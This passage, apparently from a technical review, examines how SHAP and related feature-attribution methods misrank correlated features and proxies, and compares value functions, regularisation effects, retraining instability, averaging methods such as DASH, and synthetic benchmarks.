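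Keeping to realistic combinations changes what we measure, though. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that each of the two correlated features in Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature model has a restricted importance of 0.033, below the 0.044 of a feature with half its weight, because each adds little once we know the other. They treat this ranking as correct, but an analyst who wants to rank features by weight would count it as an error.

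### Value functions that stay on the data

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, propose to keep off-data inputs but give them little weight. They fill in missing features from a fixed baseline case x′ and multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the resulting input:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) · p(x_S, x′_R)

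An input that never occurs has a density of zero, so the model's output for it no longer matters. In the example with two equal features and a baseline of (0, 0), v is zero for each feature alone and 0.5 for both together, because (1, 1) occurs half the time. Each feature therefore scores 0.25, whatever a and b are.

The manipulation that swapped the marginal scores now has no effect, but a feature the model doesn't use again gets the same score as the one it does. Yeh and colleagues' axioms guarantee a zero score only to a feature that affects neither the output nor the density. Taufiq and colleagues' alternative, which draws fill-ins as marginal values do but restricts them to the region where data exist, also gives 0.25 each in this example. When features are perfectly correlated, an on-data method can't identify which one the model uses.

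To test their method, Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and deliberately biased it by sex. They then fine-tuned it to reverse the effect of sex, but only for off-data inputs. The two versions made the same prediction for over 99% of test cases. The score for sex fell sharply under marginal values and by more than half under two estimates of conditional values, while the density-weighted score hardly changed.

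The conditional scores changed partly because a conditional average divides by the probability of the known values. If those values are rare, the division restores full weight to the model's behaviour on rare inputs, even though conditional scores are meant to stay on the data. Yeh and colleagues avoid the division, but their scores then explain a mixture of the model's output and how common the input is. In an image test that removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the model's output dropped, ordinary baseline Shapley values did slightly better than the density-weighted ones.

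### What path-dependent TreeSHAP can credit

The path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP needs no artificial inputs because it follows both branches wherever a tree splits on a missing feature, weighting each branch by its share of the training data.

A feature that no tree splits on therefore always scores zero, however strongly it correlates with a driver, because the algorithm never reaches a point where knowing that feature would make a difference. But a feature can get credit if the trees split on it, even if those splits never change the output.

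Suppose two features are each 0 or 1, equally often, and agree in 90% of cases. Two trees both output the first feature exactly. Tree A splits on the second feature at the top and then on the first in each branch, while tree B splits only on the first. For the case (1, 1), the algorithm gives:

| | Tree A | Tree B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v, first only | 1 | 1 |
| v, second only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
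| v, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of first feature | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Score of second feature | 0.2 | 0 |

The two trees compute the same decision function and were learned from the same data, yet the second feature gets 40% of the credit in tree A and none in tree B. In tree A, knowing the second feature selects a branch where 90% of the training cases have a 1 for the first feature, while tree B has no such branch. A random forest could realistically contain tree A, because each split considers only a random subset of the features, which may not include the better one.

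A split can therefore get credit for what it predicts about the splits below it, but not about those above it, because the algorithm weights the branches at those higher splits by their overall shares. A proxy that often sits near the top of the trees benefits most, and one that summarises several drivers could take credit from all of them.

The method doesn't entirely avoid sparse regions either. If we know only that the first feature is 1, tree A gives half the weight to the leaf where the second feature is 0, although that leaf holds 5% of the training data. Yeh and colleagues cite Sundararajan and Najmi's complaint that the method's assumptions about the features are unclear. The example supports this complaint, since the scores match exact conditional values for tree A and marginal values for tree B.

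### Misrankings with independent features

SHAP scores can also conflict with a feature's effect on a prediction even when features are uncorrelated. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) and several related papers, Huang and Marques-Silva construct small models for which every combination of inputs is equally likely. The features are then independent, so marginal and conditional values are the same.

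Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, use a tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the tree outputs 1. If x₁ = 0, it splits on x₂ and outputs −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. They work out the scores for the input (1, 1), and the same method gives the other three rows:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
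| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the last row, x₁ = 1 determines the output, so changing x₂ would make no difference. Yet x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 0.25. The average output is 0.75. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and learning x₁ next lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25 that cancels the gain from learning x₁ first.

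We can make the mismatch as large as we like by replacing the outputs −0.5 and 1.5 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. In the last row, x₁ still scores 0 and x₂ scores α. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) makes the same point with a two-feature family of this kind.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, also by Marques-Silva and Huang, gives a more concrete example. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. For honours students the answer is always 1. For other students it is 0, except that arts students take up 4 if they come from a non-urban household and 7 if they come from an urban one. For an urban honours student in the sciences, honours status scores 0, field of study −0.5 and household 0.08. Changing the 4 and 7 to 2 and 3 moves honours status from last place to first, with a score of 0.28. The change affects predictions only for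 arts students outside the honours programme, but it reorders the explanation for this honours science student.

### Relevance and influence

Huang and Marques-Silva judge these scores by a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the others take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For the honours student, the only abductive explanation is honours status, so the other two features are irrelevant.

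When the output is a number, the definition also needs a tolerance for how far apart two outputs can be and still count as the same prediction. Létoffé and colleagues set it to 0.5 for their two-feature tree and conclude that only x₁ is relevant to the input (1, 1). But their printed definition then treats outputs of 1 and 1.5 as the same, so x₂ = 1 is also sufficient and both features are relevant. Any smaller tolerance fixes the error and gives the result they report, so the choice of tolerance can change which features count as relevant.

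Huang and Marques-Silva measured how common the conflict is in two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for classifying fruit as ripe or unripe. They found that some irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than some relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs (20%) in the first tree and 82 of 486 (17%) in the second. These totals include every possible combination of values once, so they aren't rates among real patients or fruit. They also don't show how often an irrelevant feature ranks first. In the paper's detailed meningitis example, a relevant feature, age, ranks first and an irrelevant symptom ranks second.

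Huang and Marques-Silva discuss the objection that relevance and SHAP may measure different things. Relevance concerns what guarantees one prediction, while a SHAP score compares that prediction with the average over all inputs, including those where other features matter. In the two-feature tree, x₂ is irrelevant to the input (1, 1), but changing x₂ moves the output by 2 when x₁ = 0. Over all four inputs, the average absolute score is 0.25 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. In a perturbation test, flipping either feature alone moves the output by 1 on average. So the global ranking is not clearly wrong in the way that the ranking for (1, 1) is.

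Relevance also shares a weakness with marginal values. A sufficient set must guarantee the prediction for all values of the other features, and when features are correlated, these include combinations that never occur.

Huang and Marques-Silva reply that people have promised more from SHAP than a comparison with the average. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's early claim (2010) that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. They consider it misleading to give a score of zero to the feature that settles a prediction. Their reply is convincing against reading a single SHAP score as the effect of changing that feature. It doesn't show that marginal values credit unused features, because all these models use the "irrelevant" feature for other inputs.

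### Changing the value function again

*Explainability is Not a Game* traces the problem partly to using numerical outputs in v(S). Létoffé and colleagues therefore keep the Shapley formula and replace the value function. In their main proposal, v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the two-feature tree, with a tolerance below 0.5, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. They prove that under this rule a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

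But computing these scores is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, even for some types of model whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute exactly. Létoffé and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation, in which v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only S is fixed. Standard SHAP software can estimate the resulting scores. On six small trees from the earlier papers, ordinary SHAP misranked features for 43 of 112 inputs and this version for none. But these trees came from the group's own collection of counterexamples, and this version isn't guaranteed to avoid misranking. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) instead builds the scores directly from the abductive explanations.

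Scores based on sufficiency can also rank a weak feature equal to a strong one. Suppose the three features in Pandey's risk model are each 0 or 1, and the bank flags any customer whose risk score exceeds 0.58. Velocity contributes 0.55, so it can't trigger a flag alone, but it can with either device age (0.35) or geography (0.05). For a customer with all three at 1, velocity scores 2/3, and device age and geography score 1/6 each. Geography ties with device age, which has seven times its weight, because adding either one to velocity takes the customer over the threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.5, velocity is sufficient alone and the other two score zero.

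## When does the model itself rely on the proxy, and why does retraining change the order?

A ranking can describe a model correctly and still put a proxy above a feature that causes the outcome, because the model may have learned to rely on the proxy. Training rewards accurate predictions, and the feature that predicts best is often not the one that causes the outcome. Changing the value function won't fix such a ranking, and a perturbation test will confirm that the model relies on the proxy.

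### A by-product that is easier to measure than the cause

Suppose we want to predict lung damage from smoking. The data contain each person's own unreliable estimate of how much they smoke and a blood test for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. The blood test tracks smoking more closely than the self-report does, but we assume that cotinine itself does no harm.

Let Z be the true amount of smoking, with variance 1, and let the damage simply equal Z. The self-report x₁ is Z plus noise with variance 1, and the blood test x₂ is Z plus separate noise with variance 0.25. The best linear predictor weights each measurement by its precision, which is 1 divided by the noise variance. That gives 1 for the self-report and 4 for the blood test. We then divide by the sum of these two and the precision of Z itself, which is also 1:

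f = (1/6)x₁ + (4/6)x₂

A feature's typical marginal score is its weight times its standard deviation. This is 1/6 × 1.41 = 0.24 for the self-report and 4/6 × 1.12 = 0.75 for the blood test, about three times as high. Conditional Shapley values narrow the gap, with 0.43 for the self-report and 0.70 for the blood test, but keep the order.

Both rankings describe the model correctly, but they are misleading about what causes lung damage. A drug that lowered everyone's cotinine by one unit without changing their smoking would lower the predicted damage by 0.67 but not the actual damage.

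Measuring the cause more accurately would change the order, but more data wouldn't, since these are the weights we would get from an unlimited sample. If the self-report were as accurate as the blood test, the two would get equal weight, and if it were exact, the blood test would get none. Dropping the blood test and keeping only the self-report, however, would triple the variance of the prediction error, from 0.17 to 0.5.

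### Causes missing from the data

A proxy can also stand in for an unrecorded cause. Suppose the outcome is U + 0.1D + 0.4C, with all three variables standardised, C independent of the other two, and a correlation of −0.7 between D and U. If the data include D and C but not U, the best linear predictor gives D a weight of 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. D then ranks above C by absolute weight (0.6 against 0.4), although D's real effect is positive and a quarter the size of C's.

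Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues give a larger simulated example in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation. They generated 10,000 customers and trained an XGBoost model to predict who would renew a subscription. XGBoost is a widely used gradient boosting program that builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. SHAP's top three of the eight features were the customer's discount, the advertising money spent on the customer and the number of bugs the customer reported.

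The strongest cause of renewal, how much the customer needs the product, was not among the model's eight features. In the code that generates the data, one standard deviation of need shifts the log-odds of renewal by about 1.3, while going from no discount to the 50% maximum shifts them by less than 0.2. Discounts slightly encourage renewal, but salespeople offer bigger ones to customers who need the product less, so the model learned that large discounts go with lower renewal. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one slightly reduces it. But customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs, so the model predicts a higher chance of renewal for customers who report more bugs.

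The model did capture the effect of the regional economy, which is independent of the other features and of the missing causes.

### Proxies for causes the model can see

Advertising ranks high in the same simulation even though its effect is exactly zero. Dillon and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, the preference for simple models that training builds in. Advertising roughly equals the customer's monthly usage plus a bonus for a recent upgrade, so it can largely stand in for both features. Hidden causes don't explain its rank, because advertising depends only on monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, and the model had both. The model uses advertising, unlike the index that outranked nine drivers under conditional values, so advertising would also receive credit under marginal values.

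Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, simulated a factory where the energy used for each batch depends on the batch's size and a productivity index. The number of workers, "personnel", has no effect on energy use but is strongly correlated with it because of batch size. Every model trained on all the variables gave personnel substantial weight. In the XGBoost model, SHAP still ranked the two causes, size and productivity, first and second, with personnel third.

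Symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, did worse. Its formula used productivity and personnel but not batch size, so a marginal score of zero for batch size would be correct for that model.

Personnel adds no information for anyone who knows the batch size, the productivity index and the right formula. The models probably used it because it made a complicated relationship easier to approximate. Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem, since the symbolic formula's average error on new data was only 0.75% of average energy use. When Zapata Gonzalez asked what would happen if every batch had a size of 300, the error rose to 42%. A version that followed the known causal structure had errors of 0.14% and 0.34% respectively. However, the comparison gives the causal version an advantage, because it recalculated the variables that depend on batch size while the ordinary models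 received the old values.

### How training methods divide weight between near-duplicates

When two features carry nearly the same information, many ways of dividing the weight between them predict about equally well, and the training method determines which division the model learns. For example, two standardised features might have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 with the outcome in the training sample. Ordinary regression minimises only the squared error. Lasso adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and ridge regression adds one on their squares.

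| Method | Weight of first feature | Weight of second feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Lasso | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ridge | 0.31 | 0.23 |

(The lasso row minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of absolute weights. The ridge row minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of squared weights.)

The sizes of the marginal scores are proportional to these weights. The first feature therefore leads the second by five to one in the first row, has the only nonzero score in the second row, and leads by 1.3 to one in the third, all because two correlations differ by 0.02. With a few hundred cases, sampling noise could reverse that difference, and the two features would then swap places in every row of the table.

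Lasso's penalty is the same however identical features share the weight, because 0.4 + 0 equals 0.2 + 0.2. Ridge's penalty is smaller when they share it, because 0.2² + 0.2² is half of 0.4². *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes lasso's choice among highly correlated features as fairly arbitrary and liable to change with small changes in the data. Lasso can also keep more than one of these features. *Random lasso* (2011) gives the number as "one or a few", and in the example above the second feature enters as soon as the penalty drops below 0.2.

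Sharing weight also has a drawback. *Random lasso* points out that the ridge penalty pulls the weights of correlated features together even when their true effects differ. Suppose the outcome equals the first feature, and the second is a proxy with a correlation of 0.9. The ridge penalty from the table then gives weights of 0.62 and 0.29, so a feature that adds no information gets almost half the cause's weight. Lasso gives this proxy no weight at any penalty, apart from sampling noise. The elastic net combines the ridge and lasso penalties. According to *A Component Lasso* (2013), it gives identical features equal weights, and the correlation between two features limits how far their weights can differ.

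Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the feature that gets the first split in gradient boosting keeps an advantage. The first tree removes part of the signal that the feature shares with its near-duplicates, and later trees, fitted to what remains, tend to split on the same feature again. They simulated groups of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the top feature's share of the group's credit kept growing. The share stayed flat when they divided the trees among independently trained models and averaged the scores.

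Caraker and colleagues' algebra for this mechanism is less convincing than the simulation. It assumes an outcome that depends only on feature A, with B as a proxy. After a first step that uses A, using A again reduces the remaining error 1/r² times as much as using B, or about 1.23 times at r = 0.9. But the ratio was already 1/r² before the first step, so using A first didn't increase its advantage. They acknowledge that simple linear boosting alternates between A and B when the two matter equally. They attribute the concentration to properties of real tree models, such as threshold splits and random column sampling, but don't derive it from these.

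They also found that a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, its average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.938, compared with 0.958 for the usual practice of tuning several models and keeping the best. The large model was also the least stable when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 compared with 0.972), and it predicted worse, so feature correlation accounts for only part of the difference.

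A random forest trains each tree independently, not on the errors left by earlier trees. Each tree's chance choices among interchangeable features therefore average out as the forest grows. In the same simulations, a forest's rankings were as reproducible as those from averaged boosting models (0.978 against 0.977). However, its top five features matched the intended ones much less well (agreement of 0.375 against 0.863), and its predictions were worse.

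### Why no single ranking survives retraining

The most general result on this instability comes from Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They define three properties that we might want from a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that retraining could produce.
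- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

According to the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two features. Suppose a lending model gives income a higher score than the debt-to-income ratio, and a retrained model does the opposite. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking must then keep that order for the retrained model, which makes it unfaithful to that model. Putting the debt ratio above income would make the ranking unfaithful to the original model.

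Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof is very short, and they concede that the abstract version it shares with Arrow's theorem on voting would be "a one-line observation". The result's practical importance depends on how often retraining produces such reversals.

A model favours a proxy over another feature half the time if swapping the two features' columns leaves the statistics of the data unchanged and the training method has no built-in preference between them. Under these conditions, every model that favours the proxy has an equally likely counterpart that favours the other feature, so the order of the two in a single model's ranking is random.

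Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unevenly a single boosted model will divide its splits between two features with correlation r. Once the model has used one feature, only a fraction 1 − r² of the other's variance is new information. If each feature gets splits in proportion to the new information it adds, the first gets 1/(1 − r²) times as many as the second, or about 5.3 times at r = 0.9. This assumes that the model captures all of the first feature's information. A single-split tree can't, because splitting a normally distributed feature in two captures only 2/π, or 64%, of its variance. They therefore multiply r² by a factor α, and for single-split trees the best fit is α = 0.6.

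| Correlation | 1/(1 − r²) | Corrected, α = 0.6 | Measured, single-split trees | Measured, trees of depth 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.18 | 2.16 | 2.03 |

The correction fits single-split trees well at high correlations. The corrected ratio never exceeds 2.5, whereas the original claim was that it grows without limit as r approaches 1. For trees of depth 6, the ratio is already 1.65 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance there has little to do with correlation. These ratios are based on split counts, and the credit per split varies between features, so the imbalance in SHAP scores can differ.

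Switching to conditional Shapley values doesn't stop the reversals. In the two-feature linear case, conditional and marginal values give the same global ranking, so their rankings reverse together. Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that conditional values remain unstable for features with equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure.

### How often the order changes in real data

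In a standard dataset of breast tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models and found that the order of these two features reversed 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, reversed only 2% of the time, because one feature clearly mattered more than the other.

Their models differed in training and test data as well as in the random seed, and 162 of the 435 pairs of features reversed order more than 10% of the time. When they varied only the seed, the number fell to 102.

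They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones.

The 68% figure counts datasets with a reversal in at least one pair of features, so it doesn't show how often the top feature changes. A reversal between the 40th and 41st features counts as much as one between the first and second, and a dataset with many features has many more pairs in which to find one. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% conservative because testing 20 models often misses a pair that is just over the threshold. But it can also flag a pair that is under the threshold. They calculate that a pair with a true reversal rate of 5% gets flagged 7.5% of the time. With 50 such pairs, at least one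 would be flagged 98% of the time if the pairs were independent.

In a simulation of loan refusals, five of the eight features were income measures such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top-ranked feature, and so the main reason given for refusal, depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

Correlation alone doesn't make the order of two features change when a model is retrained. In data from Lending Club, an online lender, the applicant's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much. The order was stable for this pair and for the other two correlated pairs in the data.

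### What averaging gains and what it costs

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains many models independently, computes each feature's global SHAP score in each model and averages the scores. If two features are interchangeable, the models that favour one cancel those that favour the other, and the averages converge. The analyst then reports a tie. Finite averages are almost never exactly equal, so in practice a tie means the difference is small compared with its variation between models.

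In a simulation with correlations of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. The full method also varies the model settings and selects models that use different features, but Caraker and colleagues found that just retraining with different seeds and averaging the scores made the rankings equally stable.

The number of models needed rises steeply as two features become more alike. For a 5% error rate, it is about 2.7 × (σ/Δ)², where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For perimeter and area in the tumour data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report that the reversal rate for this pair was still 30% with 25 models and fell to zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because they had only 50 models in total, so any two sets of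 50 would be the same set.

The models also have to differ. As Caraker and colleagues note, XGBoost produces the same model whatever the seed if each tree uses all the rows and columns. XGBoost uses all the rows by default, although they state that it samples 80% of them. Their short sample program keeps the defaults and changes only the seed, so it would average 25 copies of one model and show no instability.

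Two features can also tie in the average when the model in use relies on only one of them. Suppose that half the retrained models copy the first of the two always-equal features and half copy the second. In each model, marginal Shapley values give the used feature a global score of 0.5 and the other 0. Averaged over the models, each feature gets 0.25, the same score that conditional values gave it in a single model. If a bank has deployed a model that copies the first feature, the average still gives 0.25 to the second, which that model ignores. The averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so an auditor explaining one deployed model still needs that model's own scores.

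### When one feature matters more

The coin-flip result applies to features of equal standing, and it is unclear how much two features must differ before it stops applying. Caraker and colleagues varied the true effects of two features with a correlation of 0.9. In one set of runs, effects that differed by 0.2 still led to reversals 48% of the time. In a finer set of runs at the same correlation, effects of 1.1 and 0.9, which also differ by 0.2, led to none. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy. Neither set had any reversals when the effects were 1.5 and 0.5.

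Caraker and colleagues also tested a cause against a passive proxy correlated with it at 0.9. The cause ranked first in every run. The proxy received 6.8% of the credit in a single tuned model and 8.9% under DASH, which averages over models deliberately chosen to rely on different features. At a correlation of 0.95, the proxy's share under DASH rose to 17%. Averaging therefore gives a redundant proxy slightly more credit, as the ridge penalty does.

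Unequal measurement error, unlike this kind of instability, can explain why a proxy would outrank a cause in one retrained model after another. In the smoking example, even with only 100 people in the training data, the blood test's lead over the self-report would be about five times its standard error. Nearly every retrained model would put the blood test first, and so would their average. An analyst who retrained the model to check the ranking would be reassured to find it stable, even though it placed the by-product above the cause.

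## How large are the errors in experiments where the correct ranking is known?

Real data doesn't come with a correct ranking, so researchers who want to measure ranking errors usually generate their own data. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino describe a simulation with two artificial datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features each. In both, the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features are independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation between pairs is about 0.20 and a few pairs are more strongly correlated.

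They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Then they compared each ranking with the order of the weights used to generate the outcome. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

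With independent features, the rank correlation between the estimated and true orders was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the median fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 in most cases, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three features with the largest true weights fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten. Features with little or no weight often ranked near the top.

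The scores cover only the top ten features, so small errors lower them more than if they covered all the features. Suppose the 50 true weights are evenly spaced from 0.02 to 1, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The estimated and true orders then have a correlation of about 0.99 across all 50 features but only about 0.8 within the top ten. A score of 0.8 could therefore reflect swaps between features that matter almost equally. Errors that small can't explain the lower scores, though, and they would hardly ever push a top-three feature out of the top ten.

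It is also hard to say how mild the correlation was. If every pair of 50 features had a correlation of exactly 0.20, the other 49 features would together explain about 18% of each feature's variance. But 50 random mixtures of a dozen independent factors would also have a median absolute correlation of about 0.2, and each mixture could be predicted perfectly from the others.

### Separating the model's errors from the explanation's

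Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, but they judge the methods against the process that generated the data, and the trained models may have learned something else. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network trained on data with known relationships won't necessarily use the intended features. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also distinguish the features responsible for the outcome from those that influence the model's prediction. They score explanations against the model, even when it relies on spurious correlations.

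Suppose the outcome is x₁ + 0.25x₃, and x₂ is a proxy with no effect of its own. All three features are standardised, x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, and x₃ is independent of both. One analyst fits a ridge regression with the same penalty as in the earlier ridge examples and computes marginal Shapley values. Another has a model with the true weights and computes conditional Shapley values.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
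| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight that generated the outcome | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ridge model, marginal scores | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Exact model, conditional scores | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The scores are standard deviations. Both rankings place the proxy above x₃, so both have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the true weights. The ridge model gives x₂ more weight than x₃, and its marginal scores correctly reflect this. The exact model does not use x₂, so x₂'s score comes entirely from the conditional value function.

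To tell these cases apart, we need to compare three rankings of each model's features: by generating weight, by how much the fitted model depends on them, and by attribution score. Agreement between the first two rankings shows how well the model learned the generating weights' ranking, and agreement between the last two shows how well the attributions describe the model. The ridge analyst would score 0.5 on the first comparison and 1 on the second, and the other analyst would score the reverse.

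The bank simulation's linear regressions would be the easiest models to check first. Both marginal SHAP and permutation importance rank a linear model's features by weight times spread, and 50,000 rows are usually enough to estimate 50 weights well. Cickovic and Serafino describe conditional SHAP as a separate method that is hard to scale, so their scores are presumably marginal, or path-dependent for the tree models. If the linear regressions' SHAP rankings also scored well below 1, the likely causes would be unequal spreads, heavy noise or nearly redundant features, rather than SHAP failing to describe the regression. The reported range of 0.3 to 0.8 covers all the models together, so it doesn't show how the linear regressions scored.

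A random forest or neural network has no list of weights to compare an attribution ranking with, so researchers have to define the correct ranking. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove a component of the input, such as the wings from an artificial picture of a bird, and take the change in the model's output as that component's true importance. For a linear model, replacing a feature with its average changes the output by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value, so marginal values would get a perfect score by definition. If the features are correlated, changing one at a time can again create off-data inputs.

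Conditional values do better on other benchmarks. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) compared eight attribution methods on data with a known distribution. At a correlation of 0.5, a version of SHAP designed for dependent features came closer to the benchmark's true Shapley values than standard SHAP did. On a linear dataset, most methods scored above 0.9 for faithfulness when the features were independent, but LIME's performance dropped by as much as 90% at a correlation of 0.99.

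Even when the benchmark is conditional importance, the estimates can be wrong. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports simulations in which the true conditional importance is known. With independent features, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When the estimator assumed the wrong form of dependence between two features, coverage fell to 80% for one and 88% for the other.

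Caraker and colleagues partly chose the correct answer in the simulations of first-mover bias described earlier. They gave the features within each correlated group equal true importance, and their accuracy score is highest for attributions that divide the credit equally. They describe the score as agreement with a chosen target, because the data can't determine a unique division. If a model predicted well using only one feature from a group, an attribution that correctly described it would therefore score lower.

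### When the reference data causes the change

The explainer's settings can also make correlation look responsible for a change in the scores. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on two features, once with independent features and once with a correlation of 0.5. The same formula determined the outcome in both cases. The SHAP scores were lower for the correlated data, but when the explainer used the independent dataset as its reference, they looked almost the same as those for independent features.

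This kind of shift occurs because the formula included the product of the two features. For a model that multiplies two standardised features, the average output equals their correlation, r. Each feature's marginal score is (x₁x₂ − r)/2, so it falls by r/2 when the correlation rises from 0 to r, even though the model is unchanged.

Barr and colleagues also added redundant features, built as combinations of the informative ones, and trained a new network. This time the SHAP scores changed substantially. The new network could use the redundant features, so the change may reflect what it learned.

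*Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions*, a later study from Spain's central bank, also used generated data in which the relevant features were chosen in advance. SHAP identified those features better than permutation importance did, though the results varied between datasets and models. As in the Bank of England simulation, the benchmark describes which features are relevant in the data, and a model trained on that data may rely on others.

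### Varying the correlation and the amount of data

The most direct attempt to determine whether the errors come from the networks or their explanations is in climate science. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, each of which is a feature. The outcome is the sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so a cell's true attribution is the value of its function.

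Krell and colleagues created nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlations and trained networks on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 maps. For each combination, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, which made 360 networks in all. They then measured the correlation between the SHAP attributions and the true ones for 100 validation maps per dataset.

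With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation between cells didn't reduce the attribution maps' average agreement with the truth, and at first increased it. But agreement varied more from about the sixth of the nine correlation levels, with some attribution maps matching the truth much better than before and others much worse. With a million training maps, the match was nearly perfect at every correlation level.

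To find the cause, Krell and colleagues checked how well the attributions described each network. One of their tests sets 50 random cells to zero and compares the change in the output with the total attribution of those cells. The results hardly worsened as the correlation increased, so they concluded that the attributions had stayed about as faithful and that the networks had learned different functions. Treating neighbouring cells as a single feature also made the attributions vary much less, as we would expect if each network had picked different cells from the same neighbourhood.

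This is good evidence but not conclusive. Setting cells to zero creates maps unlike those in the data, and the SHAP attributions scored lower and less consistently on these tests than a simpler gradient method. Repeated SHAP runs on the same network also gave different attributions with 1,000 or 5,000 model evaluations per map, and only became stable at 10,000.

Two differences between the studies might explain why the climate result was near-perfect and the bank simulation's was not, though neither has been tested as an explanation. The climate outcomes contain no noise, which makes it much easier for a network to recover the right function. Krell and colleagues also compare whole attribution maps for individual cases, while the bank's scores compare the order of the top ten features. The amount of data isn't very different, since the bank's models had 1,000 rows per feature and the largest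 climate datasets had about 2,200.

Krell and colleagues also found that when networks' attributions agreed with each other, they tended to match the correct ranking. They suggest treating disagreement as a warning sign when the correct ranking is unknown. This check works in their data because every cause is present and measured exactly. In the smoking example, the attributions of retrained models would also agree with each other, but they would rank the blood test first.

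### Planted proxies and unused pixels

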